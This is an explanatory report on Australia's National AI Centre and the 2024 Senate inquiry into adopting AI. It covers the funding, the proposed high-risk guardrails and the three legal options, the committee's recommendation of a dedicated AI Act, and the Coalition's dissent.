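# Australia's National AI Centre and the 2024 Senate Inquiry into Adopting AI

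## What are the National AI Centre and the Senate committee on adopting AI?

The National Artificial Intelligence Centre (NAIC) is an Australian government body that helps businesses take up AI and writes voluntary guidance on using it responsibly. It is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which leads federal AI policy for the economy. In 2024 the Senate, the upper house of the federal parliament, appointed a select committee to study how Australia was adopting AI. The committee's final report described the Centre's work and recommended a dedicated law for high-risk uses of AI. The main question in this subject is how far voluntary guidance can substitute for such a law.

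### The Centre

The Coalition, the conservative side of Australian politics, created the Centre in late 2021 as part of a $124 million AI Action Plan, according to Information Age's *Profound disappointment over budget's AI funding*. It began at CSIRO, the national science agency. Its first director, Stela Solar, came from a global AI sales and strategy post at Microsoft, Brandon How reported in *Stela Solar steps down from National AI Centre*. The Labor government that took office in 2022 kept the Centre going. Its 2023-24 budget put $41.2 million towards extending the Centre and starting a program to help smaller firms adopt AI, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Announcing 2023-24 Budget*.

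The Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI industry in Australia*, a chapter of the committee's final report, lists four roles for the Centre: helping small and medium businesses adopt AI, growing an Australian AI industry, convening the people and organisations in the field, and improving safe and responsible practice. None of these roles gives the Centre the power to inspect, order or fine anyone, so it can urge a company to test its hiring software for bias but cannot require it. The government has seen promoting AI and urging care with it as compatible, because it attributes Australia's low adoption of AI partly to low public trust.

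The 2024–25 Budget of May 2024 provided for the Centre's move from CSIRO to the industry department. CSIRO's *The National AI Centre has moved* dates the transfer to 1 July 2024. Solar left later that year, and iTnews' *"Reshaped" National AI Centre to be run by ex-Microsoft Australia CTO* reported that Lee Hickin, also formerly of Microsoft, would be the new head.

Accounts of the money behind the move differ, mostly because each leaves something out. The whole AI package came to $39.9 million over five years from 2023–24. iTnews' *Government tables $40m for "safe and responsible" AI* (2024) split it three ways:

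- $21.6 million for a reshaped Centre and a new AI advisory body
- $15.7 million for policy work, including reviews of health care, consumer and copyright law
- $2.6 million for national security risks from AI

Those sums add up. The committee's report gives the same total and the same $21.6 million, but lists only $11.5 million for the department's industry analysis and policy coordination, which leaves $6.8 million unaccounted for. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' proposals paper on AI regulation, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (September 2024), puts the cost of reviewing existing law at $4.2 million. Adding that to the committee's $11.5 million gives the $15.7 million that iTnews reported. The remaining $2.6 million is the national security money. The department's *Budget 2024-25* also lists $8.5 million over two years for coordinating AI policy, which is probably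 part of the $11.5 million.

The department spreads the $21.6 million over five years, while iTnews spreads it over four. None of these accounts separates the Centre's share from the advisory body's, so the Centre received at most $21.6 million from the measure. At least some of the money was not new, since the committee's report describes the government as "repurposing" it. Industry associations called the AI funding negligible, at about $8 million a year. The advisory body was never set up. Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025) reported in December 2025 that the department would make no appointments to it.

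### The committee

A select committee is a group of senators whom the Senate appoints for one inquiry, and it ends once it has delivered its final report. It can invite submissions, question witnesses in public, seek written answers and make recommendations, but it cannot change the law, spend public money or direct a minister. An AI law would have to pass both houses of parliament, which in practice requires the government's support. A government normally replies to a committee's recommendations, but it may reject them. The Australian Government (2026) answered this committee's two reports in a single document dated March 2026, sixteen months after the inquiry's final deadline.

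The committee could question companies, but in practice it did not always get direct answers. Senators sent Google a list of 28 products and services and asked which had supplied user data for training AI. Google replied that it trains on publicly available data and referred them to its privacy policy. Amazon and Meta gave similar answers, and the committee stated its dissatisfaction in its public report.

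The Senate set up the committee on 26 March 2024. Labor senator Tony Sheldon chaired it, and Labor, the Coalition, the Greens and the crossbench all had members on it. The terms of reference, which the opening chapter of the final report reproduces (Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence's *Introduction and background*), asked the committee to look at seven things:

- trends and opportunities in AI, generative AI in particular
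- risks and harms, including bias, discrimination and error
- other countries' approaches to reducing those risks
- uses of AI that would benefit citizens, the environment or economic growth
- ways to foster a responsible AI industry in Australia
- threats from generative AI to democracy and trust in institutions
- the environmental impact of AI

That list has no separate item for the Centre. The inquiry covered it as one of the existing policies related to adoption, industry and risk.

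The committee received 245 public submissions and held six public hearings between 20 May and 11 September 2024, five in Canberra and one in Sydney. Control of the Centre was transferred between the second and third hearings. The inquiry's original deadline was 19 September, but on 17 September the Senate extended it to 26 November so that the committee could consider any effect of generative AI on the United States election of 5 November. The committee found that AI appeared to have had no significant effect on the election.

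On 10 October 2024, the Senate committee tabled an interim report on AI, elections and public trust, with five recommendations. The final report misprints the year as 2023, before the committee existed.

### The policy already under way

In 2019 the government introduced eight voluntary AI Ethics Principles for businesses, covering matters such as fairness, privacy and accountability. In mid-2023 it asked the public whether more was needed and received 510 submissions. It published an interim response in January 2024, two months before the Senate appointed the committee.

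In that response, the government conceded that existing laws do not adequately prevent AI-facilitated harms before they occur, and that the country's response to harms after the event also needed more work. It found the gap widest for high-risk applications and for frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. But it held that many uses of AI need no regulation, and that low-risk uses should continue largely unimpeded. It promised only to consider binding duties, either through changes to existing law or through new AI-specific legislation.

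iTnews' *Gov considers mandatory guardrails for AI* lists the government's immediate steps as a voluntary safety standard, voluntary labelling of AI-generated material, and an expert group to advise on mandatory rules. David Coleman, then the opposition's communications spokesman, complained that the plan had no outcomes and no timetable for delivering any.

The expert group worked from February to the end of June. On 5 September 2024 the industry department published the proposals paper, which set out what mandatory "guardrails", the government's term for duties on those who build or use AI, might look like. On the same day the government released the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which the Centre had developed and which closely matched the proposed duties. The standard became the Centre's best-known guidance, but at the time the department presented it as preparation for legislation, not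 a substitute. Firms that adopted it would begin to build the practices that a future law would require. The department also recorded an "overwhelming view" among those it had consulted that voluntary compliance with the ethics principles was no longer enough in high-risk settings.

The proposals paper appeared after five of the committee's six hearings and six days before the last. Most witnesses therefore spoke without having seen the scheme that the committee later judged in its report.

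### What counts as high-risk

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed two routes by which AI could become "high-risk" and so attract the mandatory duties.

One way to classify a system as high-risk is by its use. An organisation would consider the system's intended and foreseeable uses and the harm they could do to people's rights, physical or mental health and safety, legal position or similarly important interests, and to groups, society, the economy and the environment. It would then consider how severe and widespread that harm might be. In the department's workplace examples, software that scans CVs and determines whether a person suits a job would be high-risk, because it can deny people access to work and discriminate against certain groups. Software that fills in payroll forms from existing attendance data probably would not be. An automated rostering system could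 be high-risk if, for example, it ignored employees' caring duties.

Canada and the European Union had preferred lists of high-risk uses. The department asked for views on both approaches but leaned towards principles, because it thought a list could capture harmless tools and date quickly. Principles, however, require somebody to apply them. The Tech Council of Australia, an industry lobby group, told its members in its *TCA Summary* that it was an open question whether firms would assess themselves or someone else would decide. A company assessing its own hiring tool would have an obvious reason to rate it as low-risk.

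The other route covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which people can use for many purposes, including ones the developer never intended. Judging these models by their intended use works badly, because by the time a harm becomes foreseeable it may be too late to prevent it. The paper is not quite consistent about which models this route covers. It first limits the category to "advanced, highly-capable" models, then proposes to apply the guardrails to all general-purpose models, and elsewhere asks whether a threshold of computing power or the advice of a scientific panel should set the limit. The choice would determine whether the guardrails bind only a handful of foreign laboratories or every developer of a modest multi-purpose model as well.

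### The ten guardrails

The duties would fall on developers, who build or adapt AI, and on deployers, who use it to provide a product or service. In brief, they would have to:

1. publish an account of who is responsible for the system and how the organisation will comply with the rules
2. identify risks and reduce them
3. secure the system and check the quality and origin of its data
4. test the system before release and monitor it afterwards
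5. make sure that people can understand the system, oversee it and intervene
6. tell people when AI informs a decision about them, when they are dealing with an AI, and when AI has generated content
7. give people whom the system harms a way to complain or contest the result
8. share information about data, models and risks along the supply chain
9. keep records that let outsiders check compliance
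10. carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the other guardrails, before it goes into use

In the CV scanner example, the company that sells it would test it, document its training data and explain its limits to buyers. The employer that uses it would tell applicants about it, train the staff who oversee it and deal with complaints. Much of this resembles ordinary good management, and a careful firm might do it unprompted. Legal force would matter most for the last two items on the department's list, because they open a firm's claims to checking. But the department suggested that developers themselves, a third party or a regulator might carry out the conformity assessment, and a seller that certifies its own product faces much lighter scrutiny than one that must satisfy an outsider.

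### Three legal options

The department proposed three ways to give the guardrails legal force and asked the public to choose between them. Each would treat the CV scanner differently. Workplace and discrimination law are the obvious existing laws to regulate it under.

Option 1 would adapt existing laws one area at a time. Officials responsible for workplace or discrimination law would review their own statutes and seek to add the guardrails where they found gaps. An employer using the scanner might then have to test it for bias under an amended discrimination law. This approach would limit disruption because businesses and regulators already know these laws. But an agency with other priorities might never make the change, and two agencies might define the same tool differently. Many existing laws also bind the business that uses a system rather than the one that built it, so they might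 not cover the scanner's developer.

Under Option 2, parliament would define high-risk AI and the guardrails once, in a framework Act. Those definitions would apply to the scanner only after parliament amended another law, such as workplace law, to refer to them. The existing workplace regulator would then enforce them with its existing powers and penalties. Employers would face the same definitions whichever law applied. The framework might still not cover the developer, because it would apply only as far as the laws that adopted it.

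Option 3 was a new AI Act across the whole economy that would bind the developer and the employer directly. The developer would have to test the scanner and pass a conformity assessment before selling it, and the employer would owe duties to applicants even if workplace law had not changed. An AI regulator, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers, would enforce the Act where other regimes left gaps. An existing law could take precedence if it offered equal protection. The department acknowledged that the Act could cause duplication, would make coordination among regulators harder, and would require time and money for a regulator.

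The consultation ran for four weeks, to 4 October 2024. Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, objected in Scimex's *Government proposes mandatory rules for high risk AI* that the short window favoured well-funded technology companies over civil society. The Tech Council of Australia welcomed the paper and backed options that draw on well-established regulators. That preference fits the first two options better than the third, which the committee later chose.

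## What did the inquiry hear and report about the Centre?

The government supplied most of what the committee reported about the Centre. The industry department's submission, number 160 of 245, described the Centre's programs and its work on the Voluntary AI Safety Standard. CSIRO, which ran the Centre until July 2024, brought the Centre's director to the first hearing. The committee took its basic figures from the Centre's own study of the Australian AI industry. Several outside groups discussed work the Centre was not doing, such as auditing AI products or testing the most powerful models.

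### The department's account

The committee's regulation chapter describes two programs that the Centre had started, taking both descriptions from Submission 160. The Responsible AI Network brought together experts, regulators, training organisations and practitioners to work on AI for Australian industry. The AI Sprint was a three-month competition in which startups and entrepreneurs built AI tools for problems such as the cost of living, supply chain resilience and changes in the workforce. A second stage helped participants develop and show their prototypes.

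These descriptions cover the Centre's aims and activities but not its results. The committee did not report how many organisations had joined the network, whether any of them had changed how they test or buy AI, or whether any prototype had reached the market. Without this information, it is hard to judge how well the Centre was carrying out its brief to improve safe and responsible practice.

Submission 160 also described how the Centre wrote the standard, which the government had asked it to produce. In February 2024 the Centre called a meeting of AI specialists to work out the scope, design principles and core content. Partners in the Responsible AI Network hosted roundtables in March, and the Centre tested the resulting ideas with a range of interested parties. Much of the design work was therefore under way before the Senate appointed the committee on 26 March. The temporary expert group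 on binding duties also started in February, so the government was preparing voluntary and mandatory guardrails at the same time.

Whom the Centre consulted matters because firms are more likely to adopt a standard they helped write, but they also have an interest in keeping its demands light. Independent senator David Pocock asked the department about the Centre's consultation list at the hearing on 16 August. The Parliament of Australia's *Additional Documents*, a register of written answers to senators' questions, dates the department's reply to 11 September, six days after the government released the standard.

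After the Centre, the committee described a separate program with a similar name. In December 2023 the government announced $17 million for up to five "AI Adopt" centres, which would demonstrate AI to small and medium businesses, advise them and train their staff. Applicants could seek between $3 million and $5 million each, and the government named the recipients in May 2024. Helping smaller businesses adopt AI was also the first of the National AI Centre's four roles, but the committee did not explain how the two programs would divide the work.

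### CSIRO and the hearings

The Centre made no submission under its own name. The submissions appendix of the full final report, *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, 2024), lists CSIRO (number 63) and the department (number 160) but not the Centre. The witness appendix shows that the Centre's director, Stela Solar, appeared at the first hearing, on 20 May 2024, as part of CSIRO's delegation. Stefan Hajkowicz, a research consultant at CSIRO's data science arm, Data61, appeared with her. The Budget had announced the Centre's move out of CSIRO less than a week earlier.

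By the time the department gave evidence on 16 August, it controlled the Centre. It sent the deputy secretary for science and technology, the head of its technology and digital division, and the manager of its AI policy branch, none of whom held a post at the Centre. Lee Hickin, who would later run the Centre, also testified that day, but as Microsoft's AI technology and policy lead for Asia.

CSIRO took some of the senators' questions at the May hearing on notice, to be answered later in writing. It returned six answers on 17 June, two weeks before it handed over the Centre. Greens senator David Shoebridge, the committee's deputy chair, had asked about an ethical framework for AI and about standards for the short to medium term. Tony Sheldon, the chair, had asked about time frames for putting safeguards in place. Both senators were evidently thinking about the period before any new law could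 take effect, when Australia would have to rely largely on voluntary standards. In August, Shoebridge also asked the department about a commitment on time frames.

The committee used CSIRO's written submission for wider matters. CSIRO named Canada, the European Union, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States as the advanced economies whose AI policies were most relevant to Australia. The European Union has a binding AI Act, while Singapore offers companies a governance framework and a toolkit for testing their own systems.

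CSIRO, which had run the Centre, also explained "sovereign capability", meaning a country's ability to use a technology for its own needs without inputs from abroad. The committee quoted CSIRO's list of what this requires in Parliament of Australia's *Developing the AI industry in Australia*, the report's chapter on industry. The list includes computing power, secure storage, skilled workers, data and the ability to manage or regulate the use of AI models in Australia, so CSIRO treated regulation as part of building an AI industry. A 2024 CSIRO report on foundation models, the large models that developers adapt for many tasks, likewise named regulation and testing systems among the tools available to government.

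### The Centre's study of the AI industry

The industry chapter opens with figures from *Australia's artificial intelligence ecosystem*, a study the Centre produced in 2023 to inform policy on the industry's growth. The Centre counted 544 Australian companies whose main business was developing and selling AI products and services. About 85 per cent of them had 50 or fewer employees. Thirteen companies were listed on stock exchanges in Australia, Britain or the United States, with a combined market value of about $73 billion. The industry's most common products were data services, finished AI tools and consulting.

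The definition excludes organisations that use AI but do not sell it. A bank that builds its own fraud detection system would not be among the 544, nor would an employer that screens applicants with a CV scanner, although the scanner's developer might be. The count therefore measures the supply of AI and is a poor guide to its adoption. It does not measure how carefully anyone uses the technology.

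The Centre set the 544 firms within a "broader ecosystem" of more than 336,000 technology companies in professional, scientific and technical services and nearly 25,000 firms in information, media and telecommunications. The 336,000 figure is probably too high. Australia's standard industry classification puts lawyers, accountants and architects in the same division, and the size of the total suggests that it includes them. The $73 billion in market value averages about $5.6 billion for each listed company, so a few large firms may account for most of it. It also reflects each company's whole business, not only its work in AI.

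The study used job advertisements to measure demand for skills. In 2022, 1.2 per cent of Australian postings were AI-related, compared with 2.1 per cent in the United States, and Australia ranked third. Its share had grown more than sevenfold since 2014, roughly double the growth in comparable countries. But the growth rate makes the change look larger than it was, because the share began below 0.2 per cent. Advertisements also don't show whom employers hired, and nearly all of the 2022 data predates the release of ChatGPT that November.

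The committee repeated these figures without criticism. They are somewhat relevant to the choice between guidance and law, because a firm with 20 staff may find free guidance useful and a formal conformity assessment expensive. They don't help with that choice for Google, Meta and Amazon, whose general-purpose models took up a significant part of the inquiry's time.

### What outside groups wanted

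The Australian Communications Consumer Action Network (ACCAN, 2024) welcomed the Centre as a way to build capability in government but felt that consumer groups were left out of AI policy. It pointed out that no consumer group was funded to work on AI, and asked the committee to recommend continuing support. The department's description of the Responsible AI Network fits this complaint, as it mentions experts, regulators, trainers and practitioners but no consumer bodies. If consumer groups cannot afford to take part, people affected by AI, such as job applicants rejected by a CV scanner, have little say in a standard that firms and specialists write.

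Other witnesses wanted money for industry. One complained that none of the $39 million for AI in the Budget was going to industry, according to AAP's *AI race being lost in climate of fear inquiry told*. More than half was for the Centre and the planned advisory body, so the witness evidently did not count government advice to businesses as support for industry. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI Institute at the University of New South Wales, told the inquiry that Australia's biggest risk was "missing out" and called for more investment in models, datasets and their use. But he also asked the government to consider a central AI regulator, and Peter Lewis of the Centre of the Public Square, part of the think tank Per Capita, agreed. Science and Technology Australia, which represents scientists and technologists, wanted the country to invest in its own industry and workforce instead of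 relying on foreign products.

At least one witness had written voluntary guidance for CSIRO. Gradient Institute's *Bill Simpson-Young presents to Senate committee* (2024) records that the institute's chief executive gave evidence for 45 minutes in May. *CSIRO publishes report on ethical use of AI* (Bushell-Embling, 2023) describes a report the institute had prepared for CSIRO a year earlier on putting the government's AI Ethics Principles into practice. The recommended practices included impact assessments, fairness measures, pilot studies and staff training.

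Submitters disagreed about how much the industry needed beyond guidance. The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry argued that fostering AI took more than rules, and suggested voluntary technical standards, ethical principles and industry codes of conduct, along with spending on skills and research. The University of Sydney's engineering faculty proposed guidelines and training for small and medium businesses, which was close to what the Centre already did. An AI research network at the Australian National University went further and raised the possibility of accreditation, registration and insurance for AI service suppliers. The Kingston AI Group, made up of Australian AI professors, wanted the government to define responsible AI so that companies could build it, but also to support whistleblowers and penalise irresponsible AI.

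The committee also repeated a warning from the government's 2023 consultation that organisations may underestimate risk when assessment is voluntary or when they assess themselves. That warning applies to the Centre's guidance, which left firms to assess their own systems.

### Calls for a safety institute or an auditor

Some submitters wanted a body that would examine AI systems directly, which was not one of the Centre's four roles. The consulting company Infosys suggested a new field of algorithmic auditing, with standards, codes and regulations to assure users that a system was safe and legal. The Kingston AI Group asked for an audit body to act as a central authority for the public and private sectors. Because foreign companies make most AI products, the group thought Australia should focus on holding them to their claims about those products. It preferred this to fixed legal requirements,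 which it expected to keep up less well with the technology. The public may have favoured something stricter. Good Ancestors Policy, an advocacy group, cited a University of Queensland survey in which mandatory audits before release were the second most popular priority for AI policy.

Good Ancestors' *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI* makes a different proposal, for an AI safety institute that would evaluate advanced systems, promote research on the safety of frontier models and work with similar bodies overseas. Greg Sadler, the group's chief executive, praised the Centre at the August hearing but said that its focus on adoption left it with a "competing requirement with safety". An agency whose job is to get businesses using AI has a reason to play down dangers that might put them off. The government would answer that caution builds trust and trust leads to adoption. That reasoning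 works better for a biased hiring tool, which customers may hear about and avoid, than for a rare catastrophic failure in a model that businesses are happy to use. Sadler was objecting to the Centre's incentives, and his remarks, as Pocock quoted them in additional comments to the report of the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, included no case in which the Centre had softened its advice.

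Hickin, then a Microsoft executive, also supported an institute. In a press release distributed through Medianet, Hickin pointed to the institutes in Britain, the United States, Japan and Korea and said Australia had the chance to join them. But Hickin described their focus as investment in learning, development and skills, which is closer to the Centre's own work than to the testing of dangerous models that Sadler had in mind.

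The committee listed further support for an oversight body from Ready Research, the Existential Risk Observatory, the researcher Peter Slattery and Australians for AI Safety. Sadler led Good Ancestors Policy and coordinated Australians for AI Safety, so the two groups were not independent. Researchers with broader interests also supported an oversight body. Among the calls for one, the committee cited *ADM+S Submission to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence* (Weatherall, Angus and colleagues, 2024), from a national research centre on automated decision-making and society. The committee reported these proposals but did not recommend a safety institute.

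### The committee's verdict

The committee assessed the Centre in a single paragraph (2.162), together with the AI Ethics Principles and the voluntary standard. It found that the three had "served to engage and build capacity" in Australian business and would continue to play an important role.

The evidence for that finding is limited. Submission 160 showed that the Centre had brought people together and run programs, which supports the claim about engagement. The claim about capacity is harder to establish, and the committee cited no measure of it. The department had tested the ethics principles with businesses in 2021 to learn what made the principles hard to apply, but the committee did not report what the department learned.

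The finding is weakest for the standard, which had been public for less than three months when the inquiry ended. In paragraph 2.59 of the same chapter, the committee wrote that the Centre "is developing" it. The committee seems to have reused the department's account from earlier in the year without updating it, although Pocock's additional comments in the same volume correctly record the September release. Senators also never got to question the people responsible for the finished standard at a hearing, because the department's officials had appeared 20 days before its release and the only witnesses at the one later hearing were from Meta.

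The committee did not name the Centre in any of its 13 recommendations. The closest is the fourth, in which it asked for more financial and other support for AI capability in Australia. The government could provide that support through the Centre or another body.

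## What laws did the committee recommend, and where did its members disagree?

The committee recommended a new AI Act that would apply across the whole economy and place binding duties on people who build or use high-risk AI. Its six members were two Labor senators, two Coalition senators, a Green and an independent. The Coalition senators, James McGrath and Linda Reynolds, dissented. They did not rule out an AI Act, but they wanted parliament to amend existing laws first and use a new Act only to fill any remaining gaps.

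### A dedicated AI Act

In Recommendation 1, the committee asked for "new, whole-of-economy, dedicated legislation" in line with Option 3 of the industry department's proposals paper. It rejected Option 1, which would adapt existing laws one area at a time. The committee expected that approach to produce inconsistent rules and leave people unprotected in areas that officials were slower to reform. Parliament would also have to keep updating many separate statutes as the technology changed.

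The committee preferred an AI Act but saw merit in Option 2, a framework Act that other laws would adopt. It agreed that some existing laws, including those on workplace safety and elections, needed amending in any case. It did not fully explain its preference for an AI Act, since a framework's shared definitions would deal with much of the inconsistency. The better argument for an AI Act is its wider coverage, and the committee came close to making it when it warned that some rights might "fall through the cracks".

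The committee conceded that an AI Act could duplicate other laws. An employer using a CV scanner, for instance, might answer to an AI regulator for bias testing and to another body for discrimination. The committee said only that the government should design the Act to minimise duplication. The national privacy regulator, the OAIC, was more worried. It told the department that a dedicated AI regulator could create "regulatory duplication and confusion", and it favoured the framework approach. The OAIC had an interest in keeping its own role, but it would also have had to share cases with any new regulator.

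The committee thought that wider coverage, better coordination and consistency with other countries outweighed the duplication. On consistency, it named the European Union, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, including the state of Colorado. Its own survey of AI policy abroad seems to weaken that point. The EU's AI Act had commenced in August 2024, but Canada's bill was still before parliament, Britain had only announced plans for one, and the US federal government relied mainly on guidelines.

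### The evidence for and against

The Parliament of Australia's chapter on regulation quotes two supporters of an AI law like the EU's. The Regional Universities Network thought such a law would suit the government's plan to leave low-risk AI alone. The Human Rights Law Centre valued the EU's requirements that developers and deployers keep detailed records and make AI-generated content identifiable. Such records could help a rejected job applicant find out how a CV scanner had ranked them.

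Other groups wanted to start with existing law. SBS, a public broadcaster, said Australia did not necessarily need standalone AI legislation because it already had relevant rules. The Financial Services Council warned against red tape in industries with their own regulation. The Governance Institute of Australia said the government could adapt the Corporations Act, the Privacy Act and the Australian Consumer Law, and recommended reviewing how well they worked. DIGI, a digital industry association, wanted the government to clarify and strengthen existing rules before it passed any new ones.

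The committee wrote that such arguments came "particularly from the big tech companies", but Human Rights Commissioner Lorraine Finlay also wanted to adapt existing laws where possible and then regulate any gaps that AI had created. Finlay and DIGI both left room for new legislation, but their approach would require the government to show first that existing law was inadequate.

The department had already identified several gaps. Many laws assume that a human makes each decision. It is often unclear whether the developer or the deployer is responsible for a harm, and people may struggle to prove that an opaque system harmed them. These problems support the committee's view that piecemeal amendments would be inadequate, but they don't show that only an AI Act could solve them.

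### Defining high-risk AI

In Recommendation 2, the committee proposed defining high-risk uses through general principles and a non-exhaustive list of examples. It thought a list alone could miss new dangers and principles alone could leave businesses uncertain. The Law Council of Australia and the Tech Council of Australia supported the combination. Presumably a listed use would count as high-risk automatically, while organisations would assess other uses against the principles. The committee did not say whether a firm could argue that its version of a listed use was harmless, or who would update the list.

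An employer might use software to rank 500 applicants and interview only the top 20. Like the department's CV scanner, this tool would almost certainly be high-risk under the principles. Discrimination is a realistic danger. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources noted that Amazon had abandoned a hiring program that favoured men. A list could remove any doubt by naming such tools.

A general chatbot is harder to classify because the same model can be used for tasks with different risks. Using it to rank the same 500 CVs is high-risk for the same reasons, while using it to write a café menu is probably low-risk. Recommendation 3, however, would include general-purpose models themselves in the list of high-risk uses, so the model would be high-risk even before anyone used it.

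### Can a model be a "use"?

Strictly speaking, an AI model is not a use of AI. The department distinguished between a model, such as GPT-4, and an AI system that people use, such as the ChatGPT app. It also put high-risk uses and advanced general-purpose models into separate categories. But at one point it described general-purpose models as "AI systems", and the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* quoted that passage when asking for clarification.

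Recommendation 3 makes more sense if the regulated activity is developing or releasing a general-purpose model, because the developer knows more about the training data than its customers do and can test the model before release. The committee seems to have meant this, since it wrote that "these developers" would face higher requirements for testing, transparency and accountability.

The law would need to state that limit, because the café owner could count as a deployer. If every system built on a listed model counted as high-risk, the café might need a conformity assessment for its menu-writing tool, which would defeat the purpose of a risk-based law. The law could avoid this by keeping models in their own category and placing the extra duties on developers.

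The committee also left open the department's question about a computing threshold. Without a threshold, Recommendation 3 could apply to a small Australian developer as well as to Google.

### What the technology companies told the committee

The committee's direct dealings with Amazon, Google and Meta strongly influenced Recommendation 3. The committee cited the companies' secrecy, market power, use of copyrighted and personal information, and "disappointing avoidance" of its questions.

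Amazon confirmed it had used a limited number of voice recordings from its Alexa devices to improve the service. But when senators asked whether it trained AI on content from Prime Video, Kindle or Audible, it said it did not disclose specific sources. Meta confirmed it had trained models on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, but did not answer whether it had also used private messages from Messenger or WhatsApp. Meta said it excluded data from under-18s' accounts, but not whether this protected children whose parents had posted photos of them.

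Google was clearer about some products than others. Its witness, Tulsee Doshi, said the company did not train models on customer data from Google Cloud or Workspace unless the customer had agreed. When asked about Gmail and Google Books, Doshi said the models were trained on publicly available information from the web.

The Parliament of Australia's *Impacts of AI on industry, business and workers* records that the companies were also guarded about copyright. Google's Lucinda Longcroft argued that leaving out works still in copyright would create gaps in a model's knowledge of modern events and social issues. The committee took this as an admission that Google used such works without permission or payment. Meta said it had too much training data to document individual items. When senators asked Google why it would not reveal its training data, Doshi mentioned the importance of protecting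 intellectual property. The committee called this hypocrisy, since Google was using other people's copyrighted work.

These answers are good evidence that voluntary disclosure is inadequate. If a parliamentary committee could not find out what data a company had used, an ordinary customer has little chance of doing so. A Stanford University index from May 2024 also supports this conclusion, giving OpenAI's GPT-4 49 out of 100 for transparency, Google's Gemini 47 and Amazon's Titan 41. But secrecy, market power and copyright disputes don't show that every general-purpose model is dangerous. The department's point about unforeseeable uses was a better reason to treat the most capable models separately.

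Some of the companies objected that compliance would be burdensome. The committee replied that any firm with the resources to develop such models could afford to comply. This is plausible for the three companies it questioned, but less so for a small developer.

### The other ten recommendations

The remaining recommendations in the Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024) cover industry, work, copyright, automated decisions and infrastructure. The committee asked for more support for Australia's own AI capability, with attention to existing strengths and First Nations perspectives (Recommendation 4). It asked the government to classify AI that affects people's rights at work as high-risk, extend work health and safety law to AI, and consult workers and employers about further rules (Recommendations 5 to 7). It also recommended continued consultation with creative workers about the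 use of their work, a requirement that developers disclose and pay for the copyrighted works they train on, and urgent work on payment for commercial AI output based on those works (Recommendations 8 to 10). The committee supported a right to meaningful information about important automated decisions (Recommendation 11). For automated government decisions, it sought a consistent legal framework and a monitoring body, as the royal commission into Robodebt, an unlawful welfare debt scheme, had proposed (Recommendation 12). It also recommended a coordinated national approach to the growth of AI infrastructure (Recommendation 13).

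Several of these proposals would work through existing law, so the committee wanted both an AI Act and targeted amendments. Its position was closer to the Coalition's than it appears from the argument over Option 3.

### The Coalition's dissent

In *Dissenting report*, McGrath and Reynolds wrote that they did "not necessarily oppose" an AI Act but considered it a last resort. They argued that it would inevitably reduce private-sector productivity but did not estimate by how much. They relied on the Financial Services Council, the Governance Institute and DIGI, and did not address the department's list of gaps in existing law. If amendments could not close those gaps, the dissenters' own condition for an AI Act would be met. They also did not discuss a framework Act, which might have suited them because it would use existing laws and regulators.

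They rejected the list of high-risk uses because sound principles would already cover anything on it. That is a reasonable objection to listing the CV scanner, although a list would save employers from working out for themselves whether it is high-risk. The objection is weaker for general-purpose models, because principles that depend on foreseeable uses could miss some of the risks these models pose.

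Recommendation 5 was the only one of the 13 that McGrath and Reynolds expressly opposed. They did not accept that all uses of AI by people at work were high-risk. The committee's wording was somewhat narrower, covering AI that "impacts on the rights of people at work", which would not normally include software that helps an employee write emails. But the committee had also criticised the department for treating automated payroll as lower-risk, because a payroll mistake could leave someone underpaid. By that reasoning, much routine office software might count as high-risk, so the dissenters had some reason to worry about the recommendation's breadth.

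McGrath and Reynolds's supporting evidence was less convincing. They cited forecasts of 200,000 new jobs and up to $115 billion a year for the economy, which came from a Microsoft executive's testimony. The department had cited a range of $45 billion to $115 billion for generative AI, from a report by Microsoft and the Tech Council. The senators also credited the department with stressing the need to minimise compliance costs for low-risk businesses, but according to the committee, the department had been listing benefits that submitters saw in risk-based regulation.

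The dissenters supported further workplace consultation, work on payment for creators and a coordinated approach to infrastructure. They backed extending work health and safety law if the extension was limited to genuine health and safety risks. They did not accept a union body's description of keystroke and email monitoring as "dehumanising". They agreed that Australia needed its own AI capability and wanted developers to be open about copyrighted training data, but did not endorse a legal requirement to disclose it. They reserved their position on the right to information about automated decisions until a government consultation had finished.

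### Was there "complete inaction"?

McGrath and Reynolds wrongly accused the government of "complete inaction on any AI-related policymaking whatsoever". In 2024 alone, the government had appointed an expert group, funded an AI package, issued a policy for its own agencies' use of AI, released the Voluntary AI Safety Standard and consulted on mandatory guardrails. *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024) reports that the government had published 275 submissions to that consultation by 17 October. The dissenters themselves criticised at length a government bill on electoral communications that dealt with AI-generated material.

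It would have been fair to make the narrower complaint that, ten months after conceding that existing laws were inadequate, the government still had not introduced the mandatory guardrails. Firms could choose whether to follow the voluntary standard.

The dissenters could consistently call for urgency and prefer existing law, because parliament can sometimes amend one statute faster than it can create a new regime. But they proposed no specific amendments or deadline, and they chose to wait on automated decisions, where the committee had endorsed a specific change to privacy law. Reviewing many statutes before deciding whether an AI Act was necessary could also take years. According to a media release from Senator James McGrath, Labor and the Greens had voted down his earlier proposal for a joint parliamentary committee on AI. The proposal shows an earlier interest in the subject, but another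 inquiry would not have bound any company either.

### The Greens' and Pocock's additional comments

David Shoebridge of the Greens and the independent David Pocock wrote additional comments, not dissents. Neither rejected any of the 13 recommendations, and both wanted the government to do more.

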